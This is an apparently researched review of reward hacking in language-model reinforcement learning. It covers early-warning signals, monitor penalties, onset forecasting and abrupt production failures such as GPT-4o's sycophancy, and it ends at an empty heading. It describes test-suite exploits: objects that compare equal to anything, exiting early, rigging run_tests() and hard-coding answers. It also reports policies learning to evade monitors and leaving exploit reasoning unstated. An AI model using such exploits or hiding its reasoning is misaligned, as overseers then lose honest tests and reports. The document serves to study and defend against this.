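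In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, was trained on 3,200 competition problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before the tests could fail, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. The gold reward came from the complete test suite. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and below 0.1 on the gold reward. Sustained hacking was defined as starting at the first of two consecutive evaluations with a hack rate of at least 25%.

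At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy a fixed set of tasks with solutions and asked three questions about each:

- Correctness self-assessment: does this solution really solve the task?
- Proxy recognition: would a limited evaluator accept it, and what might the evaluator miss?
- Exploit reasoning: is there a concrete mechanism by which it could pass while failing the task?

The policy did not see any test results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from 0 to 5. When reduced to high or low, their ratings matched human raters' on 92% of the audited examples. The joint score is the share of known hacks on which all three replies were rated at least 4. Requiring all three high ratings is stricter than requiring any one, because a policy that can identify a wrong solution may not be able to explain how it would pass.

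The table shows the order of events, averaged over runs.

| Approximate step | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 | Correctness self-assessment passes 0.25 |
| 47 | Proxy recognition passes 0.25 |
| 100 | Share of solutions passing the gold tests peaks at 0.49 |
| 103 | Exploit reasoning passes 0.25 |
| 124 | Joint score passes 0.35 |
| 164 | Hacking becomes sustained |

The joint score therefore gave about 40 steps of warning before sustained hacking began, a quarter of the time from the start of training to that point. It is the only signal here with a measured lead.

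The joint score reached 0.35 about 24 steps after the gold results peaked, too late to warn of the peak. A lower threshold would not have helped, because the score was probably still near 0.15 at the peak, and Beigi and colleagues give about 0.15 as the normal level for an honest model. This estimate rests on the score being about 0.15 when sustained hacking was still more than 60 steps away. The early decline in gold results seems to have come partly from solutions that passed the incomplete tests honestly but solved only part of the task, which a score built around deliberate exploits would not register. A developer who stopped training at step 124 would have avoided most of the hacking, but the policy would already have been past its gold peak.

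Beigi and colleagues call 0.35 a "descriptive" threshold and report no test in which they chose it on some runs and applied it to others, so it is safest to treat it as chosen after seeing the curves. They report that the order of events is the same for nearby thresholds, but the length of the lead is not. On their curves, sustained hacking follows within about 20 steps of a score of 0.55 and within about 40 steps of 0.35. The 25% line that defines sustained hacking is also a choice, and a lower line would shorten the lead. Averaging over runs hides how much the lead varies between them. The lead probably depends on the training settings too, since *SimHack* (2026) found that changing only the learning rate can markedly change how hacking develops.

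Early self-assessment is harder to interpret. The raters judged how clearly the policy assessed a solution and did not check the assessment against the test results. At step 40, after this component had passed its threshold, the policy still defended 82% of the known hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the policy acknowledged that the output was wrong. The first component's early rise may therefore show mainly that the policy had started giving definite opinions.

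The researchers also measured the three components in the policy's activations. For each component, they subtracted the average activations on low-rated examples from the average on high-rated ones, then tracked how strongly each checkpoint's activations pointed in that direction. These signals appeared slightly earlier, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. But the researchers computed the directions from the policy at step 200, when it was already hacking, so a developer in the middle of a first run could not have had them. Directions from an earlier run might work, but the study does not test whether they transfer between runs. Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy in a test without an evaluator (0.61 to 0.59), which suggests that the directions play some causal role in hacking.

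### Whether the score adds anything to the current hacking rate

Both the joint score and the hack rate rise during training, so the score might add no information beyond the current hack rate. To check this, Beigi and colleagues took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking and sorted them by current hack rate and by joint score. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low joint score | Middle joint score | High joint score |
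|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| Middle band | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

In every row, a higher joint score goes with more hacking later. Checkpoints that looked clean but had a high score ended up hacking more than checkpoints that had a low score but were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time (37% against 25%). This is evidence that the score contains information that the current hack rate does not.

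The comparison leaves out the training step, though. If runs with the same settings tend to start hacking at around step 164, a high score may only mean that the checkpoint is a late one, and a developer with records of earlier runs could predict the hacking from the step number alone. A convincing test would use runs that start hacking at very different times and measure whether the score improves predictions made from the step number. The 200 checkpoints also average only about 22 per cell, and checkpoints from the same run are not independent.

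The score also has a practical limitation, because a developer needs gold tests and examples of the exploits to build the set of known hacks. A developer with gold tests for a few hundred problems could run them at every checkpoint and see the peak directly. The score would be more useful where gold measurements are expensive, but the study covers only code. It may also help with exploits nobody has listed, since activation directions still identified the three components reasonably well on a type of exploit that the researchers left out when computing the directions.

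### High scores in healthy runs

Experiments on other models give some idea of the risk of false alarms. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended training with a hack rate of only 8% and a correspondingly low joint score of 0.10. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with the highest score of the models compared, 0.82, but its hack rate was 48%, lower than the 65% of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which scored 0.78. In all three model families tested, versions tuned to follow instructions scored higher than the base versions. A more capable model might be able to explain these exploits before any training on them, and its score would then start above the threshold, making the alarm uninformative.

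Beigi and colleagues also copied the policy at about step 180, when the joint score was 0.74 and the hack rate was 40%, and continued training under several different rewards. Under the gold reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the joint score stayed at about 0.73. A developer watching only the score would have kept seeing an alarm after the policy had recovered. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

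A high score shows that the policy has learned how to exploit the evaluator, and the reward determines whether it does. The score is useful to check before reusing a policy under a weaker evaluator, but it is less useful for deciding when to stop a run than the 40-step lead suggests.

When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the policy moved to the third. Its score for explaining that exploit rose first, 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. This lead was much shorter than the original one, probably because the policy was already hacking.

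### When the warning sign becomes the target

The main objection to all these signals is again Goodhart's law. A developer who penalizes a policy for triggering a monitor has added the monitor to the reward, and the policy can then get more reward by avoiding detection than by behaving well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this problem, in which evaluators and policies adapt to each other during training and often end up with the same blind spots. For example, in the ensemble experiments, the policies that Coste and colleagues penalized for disagreement learned to avoid it and still overoptimized somewhat.

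The strength of the objection depends on how the developer uses the signal. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models learn to evade monitors during training, and compares three uses. The first subtracts a penalty proportional to the monitor's score. The second subtracts a fixed penalty when the score passes a threshold. The third, called screening, drops flagged answers from the training data, which gives the policy the least information about the monitor. The penalties tested ranged from half to twice the reward for a correct answer. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively, but if the monitor dominates the reward, the policy may mainly learn to evade it.

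One reply is that a signal used only to stop a run never enters the reward, so the policy in that run has no incentive to avoid it. A weaker form of the incentive returns if the developer keeps restarting with new settings until the signal no longer triggers. Suppose that one run in 1,000 would hack without triggering the signal. A developer who tries ten runs and keeps the one with the weakest signal would end up with such a run at most 1% of the time. If the rate is one run in ten, there is a 65% chance that the ten attempts include at least one such run, and the signal cannot distinguish it from a healthy run. Miao and colleagues used the CSI in this way to compare a handful of settings for InfoRM. The setting with the lowest CSI also did best according to GPT-4, so this mild selection did not visibly make the signal less reliable.

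Another reply is that internal signals may be harder to suppress than visible behavior. The switch to gold reward supports this, since hacking almost disappeared while the joint score barely moved. But that training never penalized the score. It shows that a policy can stop hacking without losing its knowledge of the exploits, but not whether a policy could hide that knowledge under pressure to do so. The reasoning the policy wrote while solving the tasks already left out about a third of the exploit explanations it gave when asked directly.

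A third approach updates the reward model along with the policy. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the reward model takes the policy's hidden states as input, and a small part of it trains further at every step. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from the original reward model's 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, and the resulting policies won more comparisons despite moving further from their starting point. However, the new training labels come from the reward model's own highest and lowest scores for each prompt, not from new human judgments, so training can reinforce its ranking mistakes. Because the hidden states help determine the reward, training also favors states that score well, so developers can no longer treat them as independent evidence about the run.

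## Forecasting the start of reward hacking before a training run

Beigi and colleagues forecast the onset of reward hacking from measurements taken during a run, so a developer has to start training to get the forecast. A forecast made before training would let the developer compare training plans and run only the best one. In 2026 several groups tried to make such forecasts, mostly for tasks where an automatic check, rather than a learned reward model, supplies the reward.

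When a set of tests scores a program, each output either uses a loophole in the tests or doesn't, so researchers can forecast the training step at which hacking starts instead of a curve. They usually define the start as the first step at which at least half of the outputs hack. As in the 2022 work, they use measurements from earlier runs to forecast a new one. One curve plotted against KL divergence could apply to several penalty strengths, but the starting step depends on anything that changes the speed of learning, such as the learning rate or the order of the prompts.

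An onset at 50% also comes late. In the coding runs of Beigi and colleagues, the gold results peaked well before hacking settled above even 25%. A developer who trained until just before a 50% onset would probably have trained past the best version of the model.

### The hacking rate before training

The simplest predictor is how often the model already hacks before reinforcement learning starts. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment with a harmless stand-in for a hack. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden bonus for every story that contained a particular word, with a different word rewarded in each run.

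| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Above a starting rate of about 1%, a word reaches 50% roughly 3 to 5 steps sooner for each doubling of its starting rate. We would expect this if every training step multiplied the word's odds by the same factor. "Midnight" started at odds of 1 to 63 and reached even odds in 18 steps, so its log odds grew by 0.23 per step, compared with 0.22 for "forgotten". At that speed "Tuesday" would have reached 50% at about step 28, but it took more than 100 steps.

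Small batches probably explain much of the delay. Each step used 128 stories, and at a rate of 0.16% about four batches in five contain no story with the word, so training has nothing to amplify. The lowest rates are also uncertain. All six rates match whole numbers of hits in 640 stories, which suggests that Prime Intellect saw "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One hit in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.004% and 0.9%. Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare for training to find, and that rarity only delays the discovery. The experiment supports this for rates near one in a thousand, but did not test much lower rates.

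### Why equal starting rates can give different dates

Prime Intellect also ran experiments that kept the prompts and the hidden word, "silver", the same and changed only the scoring of the visible task, which was to write prose that met a list of constraints. When the model had to meet every constraint to score, which it almost never managed, half of its outputs contained "silver" by step 38. When its score was the average over seven constraints, which it could steadily improve, this took until step 77. In two settings so easy that the model had full marks from the start, it took until steps 47 and 51. The timing therefore depends on how much reward the model can still gain from the visible task. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting, so some of the twofold range may be due to chance.

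Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this competition in a formula. Like most of the work in this area, it uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that draws a group of outputs for each prompt and pushes the policy toward those that score above the group's average. Suppose that a behavior appears in a share s of the outputs and earns g standard deviations more reward than the alternatives. Its log-odds then grow at the rate

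2c · g · s(1 − s)

where c is a constant of the training recipe. Reflection AI measured s and g before training from a few dozen groups and estimated c from a single finished run. A version of the formula for rewards, with the same c, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. A simpler predictor, based on the best score among several attempts, reached 0.46. The formula for behaviors also predicted whether a misbehavior, such as unnecessary formatting, would grow or shrink under a changed reward.

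These are useful forecasts at a much larger scale than most experiments in this area, since Reflection AI's Beam model has 501 billion parameters. But they predict the size of the reward gain and the direction of a misbehavior, and the formula might predict timing poorly. If g stays constant, the formula implies that a behavior starting at 1.56% takes about four times as long to reach 50% as one starting at 7.81%. In Prime Intellect's runs, the behavior starting at 1.56% took 18 steps and the one starting at 7.81% took 11. The two training recipes differ, so this does not refute the formula.

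A rare hack can also become rarer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyzed an automatic check that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let q be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. In an idealized version of training without sampling noise, they proved that q grows exactly when

leakage + q · D > 0

D measures the difference between the weight changes that make hacks more likely and those that make correct answers more likely. Leakage measures whether training that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. It is negative when that training favors correct answers over hacks. With D = 1 and a leakage of −0.3, hacking declines if hacks start below 30% of accepted answers and grows if they start above 30%. Another model might have a threshold of 5% or none at all. Leakage and D also change during training,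 so the condition shows whether hacking is growing or declining only at the current step.

In experiments with different models, the hacking rate at the start of training was not enough to forecast later hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that only two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to hack in an environment with a known exploit. In a second test, the models first learned from about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed hacking, and all of them started reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. Two Qwen models peaked at 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

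Training runs with identical setups can end differently. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on a puzzle game where a familiar tool sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. Switching is the right move, so the game contains no hacking, but switching is like a new hack in that it is a rare action that earns reward. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none of the nine rules in the test and 53 learned it for all nine. At one level of rarity, 10 of 30 runs learned to switch.

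Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict the odds of success by counting. If one attempt has a chance p of switching and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

Adding up each group's probability of success over a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Reward hacking took off in one in ten runs when this number was about 10, in half at about 35 and in nine in ten at about 80. These odds were fitted to the same 400 runs. Changing the learning rate, the optimizer or the model's size moved the threshold, so a developer would have to measure it again for each training recipe.

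### A simulator of training runs

A forecast of onset should therefore be a distribution, and it should depend on the whole training recipe. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva's *SimHack* describes a simulator that produces such a forecast. For each prompt, the simulator tracks only how often the model solves the problem correctly, hacks, or does anything else, without modeling the weights.

To obtain data, the researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. They planted one of two loopholes:

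- In the first, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function. The model could write its own version that accepted anything.
- In the second, the prompt asked for minimal code and the check ran only the examples visible in the prompt. The model could write a program that returned the answers to those examples and nothing else.

A hack earned the same reward as a correct solution, 3.5 points, and a program that merely compiled earned 0.5. The researchers recorded 325 runs, which produced 19.3 million outputs and took about 9,000 GPU hours. Of these runs, 305 involved the first loophole.

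The simulator works in four steps:

1. It takes each prompt's starting shares of correct, hacking and other outputs from samples of the model before training.
2. It picks the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next training step and draws outputs at random according to the current shares.
3. It updates the shares for every prompt, including those that were not in the batch.
4. It repeats the second and third steps to the end of the run, records the onset, and starts again from the beginning, 100 times in the main test.

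For the update, the simulator converts the shares of correct and hacking outputs to log-odds against the third category and adds an offset Δ to each. Every offset starts at zero. Leaving out a smoothing term, the rule is

new Δ = Δ + η(A · Δ + b)

where η follows the learning rate. The multiplying term A amplifies or dampens what training has already changed, and the adding term b introduces new change. The simulator computes both from the batch. It gives each rewarded output an advantage, as GRPO does, and passes it on through a few learned numbers that describe how strongly each prompt influences the others and how strongly it responds to them. The researchers chose all these numbers to make the behavior recorded in a few reference runs as likely as possible.

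An invented example shows one update with η = 1. On prompt P, the model writes a correct solution 10% of the time and hacks 1% of the time. The simulator draws 16 outputs and gets two correct solutions, one hack and 13 others, all of which compile. The average reward is 1.06 and the standard deviation 1.17, so each of the three rewarded outputs has an advantage of

(3.5 − 1.06) / 1.17 = 2.08

Dividing by three gives a signal of 0.69 for the hack and 1.39 for the two correct solutions together. Suppose the learned numbers turn these signals into b = 0.56 for hacking on P and b = 0.28 for correct solutions on P. All offsets are still zero, so A has no effect yet. The hacking share on P rises from 1% to 1.7% and the correct share from 10% to 12.7%. If the hack on P also gives a second prompt Q b = 0.35 for hacking, Q's hacking share rises from 0.10% to 0.14%, although the simulator drew no output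 for Q. At the next step, an A of 0.1 would increase P's hacking offset from 0.56 to 0.62 before the new b is added.

With a 1% hacking rate, there was an 85% chance that none of the 16 sampled outputs would contain a hack, in which case hacking on P would not have been reinforced. This randomness makes simulated runs that start identically diverge, so the simulator produces a range of onsets.

### The test on unseen recipes

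The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe, and used it to forecast eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. They ran each of the eight ten times. For comparison, they repeatedly split each recipe's ten runs in half and used the median onset of one half to predict that of the other. The table gives the average relative error of the predicted median onset.

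| Recipe for the 4-billion-parameter model | Simulator | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, new | 13% | 17% |
| Random order, as in the reference runs | 14% | 28% |
| Prompts with most hacking first | 8% | 27% |
| Prompts with most hacking last | 18% | 45% |
| Easiest prompts first | 10% | 9% |
| 32 outputs per prompt instead of 16 | 19% | 40% |
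| 64 outputs per prompt instead of 16 | 8% | 22% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the recipes better than the five real runs did, with a rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets of 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the real runs. Its forecasts transferred from a small model to a larger one and from one recipe to others. Gao and colleagues did not test their formulas this way.

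The margin is less impressive than it looks. The researchers set the onset to the last step for runs that never reach 50%, which almost certainly explains the two zeros in the first row. Without that row's recipe, the averages are 13% and 27%. The median of five runs is itself noisy, so even a forecast equal to the true median would be off by about 23.5%/√2, or 17%, if both halves are equally noisy. The simulator's error is below that, probably partly because of luck. With only eight recipes, the 95% interval for the rank correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.97.

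The simulator has almost no advantage over the five real runs in predicting early onsets. The researchers scored forecasts of the step that 80% of runs reach before hacking takes over, using a loss that weights late forecasts four times as heavily as equally early ones. The loss was 7.9% for the simulator and 8.3% for the five real runs, which did better on three of the seven informative recipes. A developer who can afford only one large run should care more about an unusually early onset than about the median.

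The simulator takes less compute than training every candidate if there are at least three recipes to compare, not counting the sampling needed to estimate the starting shares. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, and one run of the larger model took about 49. To estimate the starting shares for the first loophole, the researchers drew 1,024 outputs for each of 992 problems. That is about a million outputs, the number that 17 average training runs generate. Generating outputs takes less compute than training on them, and recipes with the same starting model can share the samples.

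### Choosing a recipe

The forecast is more useful for choosing a training recipe than for deciding when to stop, because a developer who can detect hacking can see its rate during the run. The researchers designed several prompt orders by hand to delay hacking, picked four based on the simulator's predictions alone, and trained with them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Before hacking began, the share of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

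Nearly doubling the usable length of a run is a large gain, but the experiment does not show how much of it came from the simulator. The researchers apparently did not train with the hand-designed orders that the simulator rejected, and those orders might have done well too. Across the eight orders they did train with, the predicted and observed starts of reward hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

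Putting the easiest prompts first made hacking start earlier than many of the other orders did. The researchers suggest that this order bunches hard prompts together late in training, where correct solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. The advantage formula supports this. In the invented example, the single hack had an advantage of 2.08 when two of the 16 outputs were correct, but would have had an advantage of 0.48 if 12 were correct. Prime Intellect's impossible writing task probably led to early hacking for the same reason.

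Drawing more outputs per prompt also brought the onset forward in the coding runs, where larger groups meant more outputs at every step. In the puzzle experiments, which fixed the total number of attempts, larger groups made takeoff less common. Nine of ten runs took off with groups of 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. With a hacking rate of 2%, a group of 16 contains a hack 28% of the time and a group of 64 does 73% of the time, so quadrupling every group while keeping the same number of prompts produces many more groups with a hack. But splitting the same 64 outputs into four groups of 16 gives an expected 1.1 groups with a hack, compared with 0.73 for one group of 64. A developer who wants larger groups can limit the risk by using fewer prompts per step.

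### How far the forecast reaches

All of this assumes that someone already knows the loophole. The researchers planted both loopholes, and their detector labeled every output using a full set of tests. If the detector misses a hack, it labels the output "other" or "correct", and the simulator has no onset to predict. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) illustrates the danger by simulating a developer who knows about only one of several types of hack and chooses the model with the highest proxy reward after subtracting twice the rate of the known hack. Among the models trained with standard methods, the one chosen this way hacked on 28% of its outputs.

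Better logging would not solve this. Moya and colleagues proved that a run's prompts, outputs and test results look exactly the same whether the accepted answers are all correct or partly hacks, so no monitor can detect hacks from that record alone. Detecting them requires labels from outside the run. The simulator reduces how many labels a developer needs, since expensive labels on ten small runs could serve many large ones.

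The measured onset date also depends on the labeling rules. For the first loophole, a correct solution counts as a hack if the model has added a rigged test function. For the second, a program that passes even one hidden test does not count as a hack, however many answers it has hard-coded. A stricter or looser rule would move the onset even if the model behaved the same.

Very rare hacks are hard to measure even with a good detector. A prompt with no hacks in 1,024 outputs may still have a true rate of up to 0.3%. The simulator replaces such zeros with a small positive number, and the choice of that number affects how long hacking takes to appear. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to measure rare hacks more efficiently by starting the model's reasoning with text that encourages an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely that text was. Early in training, the estimates were too low by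 two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. One reason is that early hacks looked accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of them came from reasoning that didn't mention exploits.

The trend in those estimates separated the 6 cases in which hacking later passed 10% from the 10 in which it did not. EleutherAI points out that this was an easy test, because it mostly compared a model trained directly on examples of hacking with models trained on other data. The test also involved no reinforcement learning.

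The simulator has also not been tested on new prompts or other model families. The values it learns for how hacking spreads between prompts are specific to those prompts, so a developer with new problems needs new reference runs. All the models came from the Qwen3 family, and the larger had only 4 billion parameters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that hacking spread from some coding problems to others much less readily in Qwen3 models than in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Values fitted on Qwen3 would therefore probably predict that hacking starts later than it does in GPT-OSS.

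*PoEM* (2026) combines existing policies, each trained on a different reward, to preview the policy that a new reward would produce, instead of simulating the training steps. The preview could show a developer what a reward encourages without a list of known hacks. The paper recommends trusting the preview only when the existing policies cover the new reward well, and it does not test whether the method predicts rare failures that the calibration samples miss.

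## Abrupt failures in small experiments and in production training

Forecasts of the gold reward's peak assume that quality changes gradually enough for early measurements to give some indication of later ones. Gao and colleagues warned that this assumption might fail once models could behave adversarially, and heavy-tailed error would also break it. Some experiments with simple agents and with language models ended in sudden failure, and developers have described failures in their own training that their checks missed.

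### Sharp falls in simulated tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments, where they drove cars in traffic, set restrictions during a COVID epidemic, chose insulin doses for a diabetic patient, or played the Atari game Riverraid. For each environment the researchers wrote a true reward and at least one proxy that was wrong in a known way. Some proxies gave a term the wrong weight, some replaced a quantity with a related one, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the environment.

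The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training time, the precision of the available actions and observation noise. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In some cases true reward fell sharply once capability passed a threshold, a change the researchers call a phase transition.

| Environment | Proxies tested | True reward fell as capability grew | Fall was sharp |
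|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

When a proxy failed in these environments, it usually failed suddenly. The researchers designed the flaws themselves, so these counts do not estimate how often real proxies fail abruptly.

In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depends on average commute time, while the proxy uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic moving fast. Suppose 20 highway cars travel at 30 meters per second, and merging would slow all 21 cars to 28. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though the car never arrives.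 Because there is little middle ground between merging and stopping, the true reward drops abruptly.

Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to keep such systems safe, and they proposed anomaly detection as an additional safeguard. Their detectors compared an unknown policy with a trusted one to decide whether the unknown policy was misaligned. Each detector used either the average or the range of the difference between the two policies' action distributions.

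The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a misaligned policy gets a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one, so random guessing scores 50%. Scores ranged from about 45% to 89% across five tasks, and no detector was best on all of them. On the COVID task, the range-based detector scored 88% and one based on the average difference scored 45%. On a traffic task whose proxy reward covered only part of the road, they scored 57% and 75%, respectively. A developer could not tell from these results which detector to use on a new task.

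The detectors also ran on policies that had already finished training, so they could at best detect a failure, not forecast it. Like KL divergence, they measure how far a policy has moved from a reference, which does not show whether the change is harmful.

### Why the language-model curves look smoother

These cliffs differ from the smooth humps of Gao and colleagues partly because the plots have different horizontal axes. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the distance a policy had moved, with many closely spaced points. Pan and colleagues often compared separately trained agents of different sizes, and a smooth decline can look like a cliff on such a plot. Suppose that, in the earlier invented run with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a larger agent moves three times as far along the same curve as a smaller one. The smaller agent ends at d = 6.7 with a gold reward of 0.74, and the larger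 one ends at d = 20 with 0.01. If these were neighboring points on a plot against agent size, the whole gain would seem to vanish at once.

The axis can't explain the merging car, though, because there the behavior changed in kind. The example shows why it is risky to find a safe stopping point with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one, which may find a strategy that the small one missed. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, too few to rule this out.

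Averaging over prompts probably explains more, because it can hide sudden failures on individual prompts. Suppose that each prompt's gold reward rises by 0.1 per unit of d until the policy finds an exploit for that prompt, which lowers its gold reward by 2, and that the reward then resumes rising at the same rate. If these drops are spread evenly between d = 4 and d = 20, the average rises to 0.4, then declines gradually to zero. If every prompt fails at d = 12, the average rises to 1.2, then drops to −0.8. The two curves are identical up to d = 4 and meet again at d = 20. A developer who measured the gold reward up to d = 11 would see the decline in the first case but only steady improvement in the second.

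An average curve is smooth when prompts fail at different times. The traffic agent had only one task, so its whole curve changed when its strategy did.

The kind of proxy matters because it affects whether prompts fail together. A learned reward model has many errors, and an answer that it overrates on one prompt may not score well on another. In the riddle about something full of holes, the exploit was a particular wrong answer. A flawed formula or test suite can have one weakness that is exploitable on every prompt. This explanation is a plausible guess, because none of these experiments varied the axis, the averaging and the proxy separately. Gold-reward curves for individual prompts would test it. If it is right, they should show sudden drops even where the average is smooth.

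### Language models that fail suddenly

Language models can fail abruptly too, and the clearest examples involve weaknesses that apply across prompts. In *Steering RL Training*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could earn full reward on programming problems by overwriting the function that checked its solutions, a loophole that *SimHack* also planted. The model learned to hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every observed run. The same trick works on every problem, so once training finds it, the model doesn't need a new one for the next problem.

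A learned evaluator can also have such a weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each solution. Reasoning accuracy improved and then leveled off. The researchers deliberately kept training far beyond that point, and accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The policy had learned to make the evaluator answer "yes" about incorrect solutions, and its reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task.

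A developer could have avoided this collapse without forecasting it, by stopping when accuracy leveled off. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, also stabilized training and prevented the collapse. If this works in other settings, a small labeling budget may be better used to correct the reward than to measure a curve.

But true reward does not always plateau before it drops. In the *Countdown-Code* runs, when cheating began, true reward plateaued for two Qwen models and dropped for two others. A rule triggered by a plateau would have protected the first two models but might have been too late for the others.

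A period without hacking may also be misleading. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that began solving problems legitimately but later went back to hacking. The researchers suspected that correct solutions were earning too little reward to compete with hacks. To test this, they limited how many correct outputs could contribute to each training update, with limits from 50 down to 10. Hacking returned sooner under lower limits in both models tested, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With easier problems and no limit, the Phi model never returned to hacking, but the Llama model, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did.

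This is a problem for formulas with a single peak, because a run can appear to recover and then fail. The result is more encouraging for forecasts based on the training recipe, because the return of hacking followed from the supply of correct solutions, which developers can measure, and moved in a consistent direction when the researchers changed that supply. The evidence covers only two small models.

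Some divergences are gradual. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), an account of training on one or a few GPUs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma also warns about a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when he expanded it to 500 samples. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500, so an apparent sudden drop in a small evaluation may be noise.

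### The GPT-4o update

Production failures are harder to interpret than failures in experiments because companies publish only part of what they measured. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the most detailed account of a failure in a chat model's training. It covers the GPT-4o update that the company withdrew that April.

OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

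The effect of such a combination can be abrupt even if every change is small. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 from the reward for a flattering answer, and two separate changes each add 0.3. Either change alone leaves a net penalty of 0.2, but both together produce a net bonus of 0.1, and training starts to reinforce flattery. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would see no problem. An overoptimization curve measured under the old mixture would not reveal it either, because the new mixture is a different proxy.

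Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as math, coding, personality and general usefulness, were generally positive. Users in small A/B tests also seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy.

OpenAI discounted a warning from some expert testers, who reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off but did not explicitly identify flattery. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good.

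The A/B tests were a poor gold standard for this failure. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its A/B measures, and the update also trained the model on such ratings. If users reward agreeable answers, the proxy and A/B scores for those answers would both be too high. A curve of A/B results against the amount of training might have kept rising as the model became more flattering. The testers' impressions were vague, but they came from a different source, so they could differ from the reward.

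OpenAI did not publish quality measurements from successive checkpoints, so we don't know whether an earlier one was better. If the new reward mixture favored flattery from the first step, the reward itself was the problem, and no stopping point would have kept the update's benefits without the flattery.

In another case, the change built up slowly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Mentions seemed to increase over several model releases. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. Tracking the count from one release to the next could have predicted further growth, but only if someone had thought to count goblin mentions. Any average over all responses would have diluted the change.

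### Loopholes that outpaced repairs

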